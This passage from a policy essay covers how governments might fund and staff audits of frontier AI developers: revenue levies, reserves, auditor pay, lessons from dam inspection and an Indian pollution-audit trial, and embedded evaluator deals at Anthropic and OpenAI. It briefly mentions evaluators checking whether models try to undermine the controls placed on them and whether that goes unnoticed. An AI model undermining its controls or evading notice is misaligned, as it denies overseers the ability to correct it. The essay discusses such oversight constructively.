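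The middle estimate for auditing the five or so American frontier developers was 50 staff. At about $500,000 each, roughly what the nuclear industry pays for a year of a federal regulator's direct work, they would cost $25 million a year. The European Commission spent about as much on computing, outside experts and other expenses under the DSA as it did on staff. Adding these expenses in the same proportion brings the total to $50 million. That total is fairly generous, because the nuclear figure already includes managers and offices, but running large models thousands of times is also expensive.

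| Audit staff | Yearly cost | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (low estimate) | $11 million | 0.02% |
| 50 (middle estimate) | $50 million | 0.1% |
| 170 (high estimate) | $170 million | 0.34% |

OpenAI shouldn't pay for all of this. If the developers' combined AI revenue were $100 billion, charging them 0.05% of it would cover the middle estimate.

A fixed rate would still be a mistake, because revenue and audit work can grow at different speeds. If the workload and its cost doubled every year, the $50 million budget would have to reach $400 million after three years, but a 0.1% levy would still raise only $50 million if revenue stayed the same. If revenue grew faster than the work, the levy would raise more than the auditors needed, and legislators would be tempted to spend the rest elsewhere. A safer method, which Ofcom uses, is to decide what the audits will cost and then calculate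 the rate.

### What to base the charge on

Once a government has a budget, it must decide how to divide it. Each of the obvious bases has a drawback:

| Base | Where governments use it | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue | Britain's online-safety fees | Loss-making firms still pay | Mixed businesses must separate their AI revenue |
| Number of users | The DSA, with a cap based on profit | Reflects how many people a service reaches | Misses models used only inside a company |
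| Training compute | New York and Illinois, as a threshold only | Identifies developers before they have sales | Ten times the computing power doesn't mean ten times the audit work |
| Equal charge per developer | Possible under New York's law | Simple | Heaviest for the smallest payer |
| Hours or evaluations | American nuclear regulation; English building control | Follows the work | Gives firms a reason to submit fewer models |

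An hourly charge for AI audits would be affordable. At the US nuclear regulator's rate of $337 an hour, an evaluation taking 140 eight-hour days would cost about $377,000. But a developer could avoid some charges by calling a new model an update to an old one.

Fees based on developers' AI revenue are probably the best way to fund most of the oversight budget. The EU charges a similar fee to critical technology suppliers to banks and other financial firms. The fee recovers supervisors' full costs in proportion to each supplier's relevant turnover in the EU, according to the text on Eurlexa. Regulators could also charge by the hour for work that one company causes, such as investigating a serious incident, so that careful developers don't pay for a careless one.

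Revenue figures are always out of date. Britain's first invoices, for 2026–27, were based on revenue from 2024. If a company's revenue doubled every year, its 2024 figure would be a quarter of its 2026 figure. The regulator would still collect its full budget, because it sets the rate to cover its costs, but the fastest-growing company would pay a smaller share than its current revenue warrants. An AI regulator would do better to use revenue from the latest audited year and correct the bills later.

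### Thresholds, reserves and the size of the budget

Ofcom considered any threshold between £200 million and £500 million suitable, according to CMS's *Online Safety Act*. The regulator wanted to spare smaller companies the paperwork while keeping a reasonable number of payers. With a threshold of $500 million and a rate of 0.1%, earning one dollar over the threshold would raise a developer's fee from nothing to $500,000. Charging developers only on revenue above the threshold would remove that jump, but the rate would have to be slightly higher for everyone to raise the same total.

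The yearly correction works well in both the EU and Britain, and an AI levy should copy it, but it can't cover a sudden mid-year expense. A reserve could pay for an urgent investigation, court-ordered refunds, or repairs to the auditor's own systems, like those that interrupted AISI's hacking tests in 2026. A reserve of half a year's costs, or $25 million in the middle case, seems reasonable, and the regulator could build it up over several years.

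Someone must still decide how large the budget should be. New York's law makes developers cover the office's costs but doesn't specify how many people it should have. California's dam fees recover only the cost of posts that legislators have approved, so charging fees doesn't guarantee enough staff. The yearly outside check on staffing suggested for bank supervisors would help here too, if it came before legislators voted. Developers should be able to challenge the arithmetic but not veto the total.

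### Small firms, foreign firms and free models

A revenue threshold largely answers the usual complaint that regulatory fees protect large companies from new competitors. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay nothing in New York or under a similar federal levy. The staff time and legal advice needed for an audit could be a much heavier burden than the fee, so legislators should worry more about the audit duties they place on small developers.

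Moving abroad wouldn't exempt a company from a levy based on where it sells. New York's law covers models that developers deploy or operate in the state, and foreign-owned services pay most of the EU's platform fees. A company could leave the market, but few would give up New York or the EU to save 0.1% of revenue.

Developers would have a fairer complaint if several governments charged the same revenue. If the United States, the EU and Britain each took 0.1% of worldwide revenue, a developer would pay 0.3%, partly for auditors to repeat one another's work. Charging only local sales would avoid the overlap, but Britain would then need a rate 20 times as high to raise the same amount from a developer that earned 5% of its revenue there. Sharing audit results would be a better way to reduce the total.

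Developers of open-weight models are harder to charge. A developer that gives away its model may have little revenue, and once the weights are public, it can't bill the people who run copies. The New York levy would not apply to a well-funded laboratory that had trained a very large model but earned less than $500 million. Governments could charge the cloud companies that sell access to open models, but this would not cover anyone who ran a copy privately.

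For now it would be simpler to test the most important open models with money from the common budget. Evaluating five a year at $377,000 each would cost about $1.9 million, less than 4% of a $50 million budget. Commercial developers would object, with some justification, to paying for tests of free competitors. Taxpayers could cover this part, since the public benefits from knowing about models that anyone can download.

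### When a few companies pay for everything

Ofcom has more than 40 potential payers, and the DSA covers 28 services. An AI levy might have only five payers, one of which could supply half the money. If that company failed, or revenue fell across the industry, the auditors could lose much of their income just as developers were trying to cut costs.

At a fixed rate, a 40% fall in developers' revenue would reduce the regulator's $50 million budget to $30 million. A $25 million reserve could cover the loss for a year. If the regulator instead set the rate to recover its costs, it would still collect $50 million, but it would have to raise the rate by about 67%, for example from 0.1% to 0.17%. A healthy company could easily pay that, but a failing one might not.

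Collecting fees in advance would also help. The Commission requires platforms to pay by December 31 for the following year, so a company that collapses in March has already paid for that year's supervision. After that, the legislature should guarantee a minimum budget from taxes. A bankrupt developer can't pay for an audit, but somebody would still have to make sure its model weights were secure and find out who was buying them.

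## Finding the people: public hiring and private inspectors

If private auditors examined the AI developers, a government would still need about 31 staff, compared with about 50 if it did all the work itself. Needing fewer staff helps because public bodies struggle to keep engineers even when they have money. But private inspectors have a reason to please whoever hires them. In a trial in India, pollution auditors reported far more honestly once the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. AI developers still choose nearly all of their outside evaluators.

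### Texas trains engineers for private firms

Texas can't match the salaries at private engineering companies, so its dam safety programme has the most success hiring new graduates, who work under its licensed engineers. After several years, most of the graduates get licences and leave for private firms, according to TCEQ. The agency introduced recruitment bonuses and targeted pay rises in fiscal year 2018, but it was still losing people in 2021.

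The bonuses may have kept a few engineers from leaving. Some licensed engineers evidently stay, since the 26 staff in 2021 included 15 of them and only eight graduates. But even modest turnover creates a steady need for hiring and training. A Texas graduate usually needs four years' experience for a licence, so about two of the eight would qualify each year. If both left, the programme would have to hire two people a year to stay the same size. New dam safety staff can take two years to train, so about four of the 26 would be in training at any time.

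Some of those who leave presumably go on to design or inspect dams for owners, so the public still gets some benefit from their training, but it doesn't help TCEQ finish its inspections.

Each year a federal agency, the Natural Resources Conservation Service, inspects 80 of the dams it has supported and sends the reports to TCEQ, whose staff write to the owners. Texas had 1,806 dams on a five-year inspection cycle, which meant about 361 inspections a year, so the federal agency was doing more than a fifth of them. TCEQ also suggested hiring contractors, overseen by its own staff, if legislators would fund only a few of the 11 posts it wanted.

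### What governments can pay an AI evaluator

AI auditors have the same choice as Texas engineers, but the difference in pay is larger. The figures below come from official pay rules and job advertisements:

| Employer | Yearly salary |
|---|---|
| US civil service, ordinary maximum (2025) | $195,200 |
| US civil service, maximum for a "critical position" (2025) | $250,600 |
| US Tech Force, two-year federal posts (announced December 2025) | About $150,000 to $200,000 |
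| AISI technical staff (2025) | £65,000 to £145,000, or about $87,000 to $195,000 |
| Anthropic alignment researchers (2025) | About $315,000 to $340,000, plus shares |

Anthropic's lowest advertised salary in that range was about 60% above the top of AISI's scale, before counting any shares. A few people can earn vastly more. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which is ten years of CAISSI's budget. (Meta said that such offers went to very few people.)

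AISI's salaries are high for the British civil service. The institute adds a technical allowance to the ordinary salary, and the employer's pension contribution is worth about 29% of basic pay. Its record suggests that a public body can recruit good people without matching private salaries. It had more than 100 technical staff by the end of 2025, probably because it offered work that few other employers could provide and early access to new models. Its jobs would be less attractive if developers stopped sharing their models.

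Private evaluators also compete for these people. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, seven times CAISSI's yearly budget, although the money may have to last several years.

The work lost to staff turnover can be estimated in the same way as for Texas. Suppose an AI audit body takes three months to fill a vacancy, and a new auditor does half as much work as an experienced one for the first six months. The body then loses half a year's work each time an auditor leaves. If auditors stay for three years on average, it loses a sixth of its capacity and needs 60 posts to do the work of 50. If they stay for five years, it needs about 56.

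At about $500,000 per post, including overheads, saving four or so posts would save roughly $2.2 million a year. The body could pay each auditor about $40,000 more and break even if the rise kept people for two extra years. Experience in Texas suggests that it might not. But legislators who refuse a pay rise to save money should also count the cost of vacancies.

### Faster hiring and borrowed experts

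Since the end of 2023, American agencies have had a "direct-hire" power for AI posts, which lets them skip the usual ranking of applicants. This makes hiring faster but doesn't raise the salary. To pay more than the ordinary maximum, an agency needs approval from the government's personnel office, which consults the White House budget office, and Congress limits how many "critical" positions can receive the higher pay. An agency could offer it to a chief scientist or a few specialists, but probably not to 50 auditors.

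Another way is to put the experts in an organisation outside the civil service. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. The government pays for such centres, but a university, nonprofit or company runs them and employs the staff, so ordinary federal pay limits don't apply in the same way. The Federation argues that the laboratory could recruit from the same pools as industry. It would still need enough money to match industry salaries, and a budget the size of CAISI's would cover few of them.

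Federal agencies can also borrow employees from universities and qualifying nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The loan lasts two years and can be extended for two more, and the lending institution can keep paying part of the salary. The Act doesn't cover private companies, but the US Tech Force does draw on them, and its partners include OpenAI.

A developer's employee would know a lot about how frontier models fail but be an awkward choice of auditor. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests or those of an employer they have arranged to join. Someone on loan from OpenAI couldn't audit OpenAI, and Anthropic would reasonably object to showing that person an unreleased model. There are only about five frontier developers, so avoiding both problems would leave that person very little to audit. An agency could still use borrowed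 staff to build tests, advise on computing or train its permanent auditors.

Someone who leaves a developer permanently is a better prospect, but may hold shares that are hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. These reduce conflicts of interest but make recruitment harder, since an auditor who must wait a year before taking a job at a developer will probably want higher pay or won't apply. A shorter ban that covers only the companies a person has recently worked for or audited would hinder hiring less.

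Borrowing staff can also be slow. England's Building Safety Regulator took five to six weeks to assemble each team, and an audit body that has to examine a model before its release can't wait that long.

### When the owner hires the inspector

Michigan requires dam owners to have a licensed engineer inspect high-hazard dams every three years, significant-hazard dams every four, and low-hazard dams every five. Kansas also requires owners to hire a licensed engineer to inspect high-hazard dams every three years and significant-hazard dams every five.

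This makes owners pay for routine inspections and lets the state use engineers it couldn't afford to employ. It also means that an engineer who finds an expensive defect is giving bad news to a customer. Licensing offers some protection, because an engineer who lies about a dam can lose their licence. But an ordinary engineering licence doesn't show that someone understands old spillways, and it doesn't stop an owner from choosing an engineer known for recommending few repairs.

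Britain has a stricter version. Under the Reservoirs Act 1975, the owner of a large reservoir must choose an engineer from a panel that the government appoints on the advice of the Institution of Civil Engineers. Appointments last five years. A supervising engineer watches the reservoir continuously and may be the owner's employee. At least every ten years, a second panel engineer, who can't be on the owner's staff, fully inspects it. The owner must carry out any safety work this second engineer calls for or appeal to a referee, and in England the Environment Agency can enforce this requirement.

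The panel therefore addresses the engineer's competence, and the Act gives the engineer's findings legal force, but the owner still chooses and pays the engineer. No one in Britain has died in a dam failure since 1925, though the engineers' work is only part of the reason.

On August 1, 2019, part of a concrete spillway collapsed at Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire, and about 1,500 people had to leave the town of Whaley Bridge. A panel engineer had inspected the reservoir the previous November. The government asked David Balmforth, a civil engineer, to investigate. His *Toddbrook Reservoir Independent Review Report* (2020) concluded that the most likely cause was the spillway's poor design, made worse by intermittent maintenance. As at Oroville, qualified people had inspected the site regularly, but no one had corrected a weakness that had been there for decades.

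Balmforth's second report, in 2021, reviewed the whole system. It kept the basic arrangement of owners and panel engineers but recommended matching the rules more closely to the danger each reservoir poses and giving the Environment Agency a stronger role. The government has also had to consider where future panel engineers will come from, because private inspection spares the civil service from hiring inspectors but doesn't increase the number of experts.

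### What changed when auditors stopped working for the plants

The best evidence on how to supervise private inspectors comes from Gujarat, where the state required certain industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial at 473 of these plants. (The trial in which extra government inspections achieved little involved the same regulator.)

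About half of the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to how well their readings matched the repeat measurements.

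Under the old system, the audit reports were very unreliable. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as if auditors had picked a number that would pass.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so lack of skill can't explain the false readings. The plants responded by cutting pollution modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction at the plants that polluted most.

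The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the plants got them all at once. A government that copied only the random assignment, or only the central pool, might see much less benefit. But the combination makes sense, because random assignment keeps auditors from winning next year's contract by being lenient, the fixed fee removes the excuse for a cheap audit, and the re-checks make lying risky.

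Audits of AI models will be harder to re-check than measurements of a chimney. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, and the measurement has a correct answer. Another auditor can rerun tests on an AI model only if the developer keeps that exact version with the same filters and tools. Even then, two competent auditors may disagree about whether a result is dangerous. A government could more easily re-check test scores, searches of company records and whether interviews took place than a judgement that the overall risk is low.

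### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Since October 2026, the six METR employees inside Anthropic have had access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes. METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but the company also decides which passages fall into those categories.

Those terms are better than METR's earlier ones. METR published its review of Anthropic's misalignment risks on October 20 under an older agreement, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. The company made no redactions to that review, according to Jurkovic and colleagues. It redacted much more of the assessment of how far AI was speeding up its research, saying that the information could help other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and published a table of the important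 evidence that it was and wasn't able to discuss. Outsiders can therefore tell roughly how much they must take on trust, but they can't check the evidence that was withheld.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no money for its assessment. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators who will try to break Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

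Anthropic itself said pooled or government money would be better, but that neither existed yet. That is a fair explanation for a temporary arrangement, but Accenture still has a conflict of interest because it has a fee and a wider business relationship to protect. The company aims to propose ways for governments to pay for and support such work by mid-December 2026, according to EconoTimes.

### OpenAI's four assessors

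OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. If all six work full-time, that comes to about 500 person-days. METR spent about 138 at Anthropic, and the high estimate for evaluating a model before release was 400. A thorough investigation of one kind of risk can evidently take more work than most staffing plans would allow for a whole model.

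*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve each person who takes part. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publicly disclose which requests for further access OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be among the riskiest.

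METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. It may improve the models without the public learning much about them.

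| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can redact information in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information; employees' statements need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can redact non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
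| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records from one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

One of the more troubling rules covers employees' statements. Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz explains. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm a point. If an employee outside the approved group approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That might well deter an engineer with a complaint about management.

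Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Starting with a pilot is reasonable, but bank examiners can interview a bank's staff without the bank's permission.

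There are still good reasons to want evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. An outsider who sees a model only in the week before its release would also miss how the company monitors it and responds to warnings.

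Unpaid evaluators have no fee to lose, but those whose research depends on being invited back still have a reason to be lenient, much as a Gujarat auditor had a contract to lose. Transluce, for example, intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with deeper access, and OpenAI hasn't finalised the details. This incentive needn't change anyone's findings. METR partly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold and said so publicly. But auditors' good character is a weak safeguard to rely on as their number grows.

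### Who should choose the auditor?

The Gujarat evidence favours taking the choice of auditor away from the developer, as the clearing house proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would do. But assigning AI auditors purely at random would be a mistake while so few organisations can do the work. A firm that specialises in biological weapons shouldn't get a computer security audit by lottery. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If five firms were accredited, but one had a commercial tie to the developer and another had audited it the previous year, the clearing house would have three left to choose from, perhaps only one of them with the right skills. It could draw lots among the qualified firms that have no conflicts of interest, and rotate them every few years. A government could also assign a group of firms to each audit, so that one supplied the security specialists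 and another the model testers.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, which would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor. Their accreditation programme would have tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, much as Britain has different panels of reservoir engineers. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American companies' financial auditors since the Enron scandal. This body could revoke a firm's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

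They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A levy on developers could fund a central pool, like the one in Gujarat, that pays a fixed rate for each type of audit. The rate has to cover the time a proper audit takes. If it covers two weeks' work and the audit takes two months, even independent auditors will cut corners.

Accreditation should cover an auditor's security as well as its expertise. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An intruder at an audit firm with access to several developers could find secrets from all of them, so developers have a legitimate reason to insist that auditors work at the developers' offices and on their equipment.

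Evaluators also need some common rules for their methods. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, as EconoTimes reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's four priority areas and seven principles, including time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible when a report would show attackers how to misuse a model, but an accrediting body should set the deadline. Otherwise, a company could keep an embarrassing finding private while it worked on a fix.

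### The staff a government still needs

Michigan shows how much public work remains when private engineers do the inspections. Under the reviewers' plan, dam owners would arrange about 298 inspections a year. At four person-days each, these would occupy about five full-time engineers. ASDSO calculated that the state would still need 11 staff, plus help from a consulting firm equal to nearly two more. State engineers would still handle the reports on high-hazard dams, and only the state could take action against an owner.

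An AI audit body could divide the work similarly. The table starts from the middle estimate for five developers. It assumes that private auditors examine the models, safeguards and internal systems, that reading their reports takes a tenth as long as the audits, and that government staff repeat a fifth of the work as a check. These proportions and the 200 person-days for accreditation are guesses.

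| Task | Government does everything (person-days) | Private auditors examine the developers (person-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Examine models, safeguards and internal systems | 4,900 | 0 |
| Read the private auditors' reports | 0 | 490 |
| Repeat a fifth of their work | 0 | 980 |
| Accredit and assign auditors | 0 | 200 |
| Follow up incidents | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Enforce the rules | 300 | 300 |
| Build and maintain tests | 2,340 | 2,340 |
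| **Total** | **8,620** | **5,390** |
| **Government staff needed** | **50** | **31** |

The private firms would need about 29 people, so the system would employ 60 instead of 50. It would need more experts, who are scarce, partly because somebody has to check the auditors. Its advantage is that the firms can set their own salaries, and a government has to fill only about 31 posts at public rates.

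Re-checks account for about six of those posts and will be an obvious thing to cut when money is short. Cutting them would bring back part of the problem in Gujarat, where auditors had little reason to expect anyone to catch a false reading. A government could instead save up to 13 posts by hiring firms to build its tests, as CAISI has done with Scale AI. It would then need a few people who could tell a good test from a bad one, and they are easier to keep if they also do some testing.

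Government staff also need to see the full reports. Transluce will give OpenAI's board committee an unredacted version of its findings, but the Illinois audit law requires developers to send the state only a redacted one. A state engineer in Michigan can read everything the owner's engineer wrote. Without the same right, 31 government auditors could check little more than whether each AI report had arrived on time.
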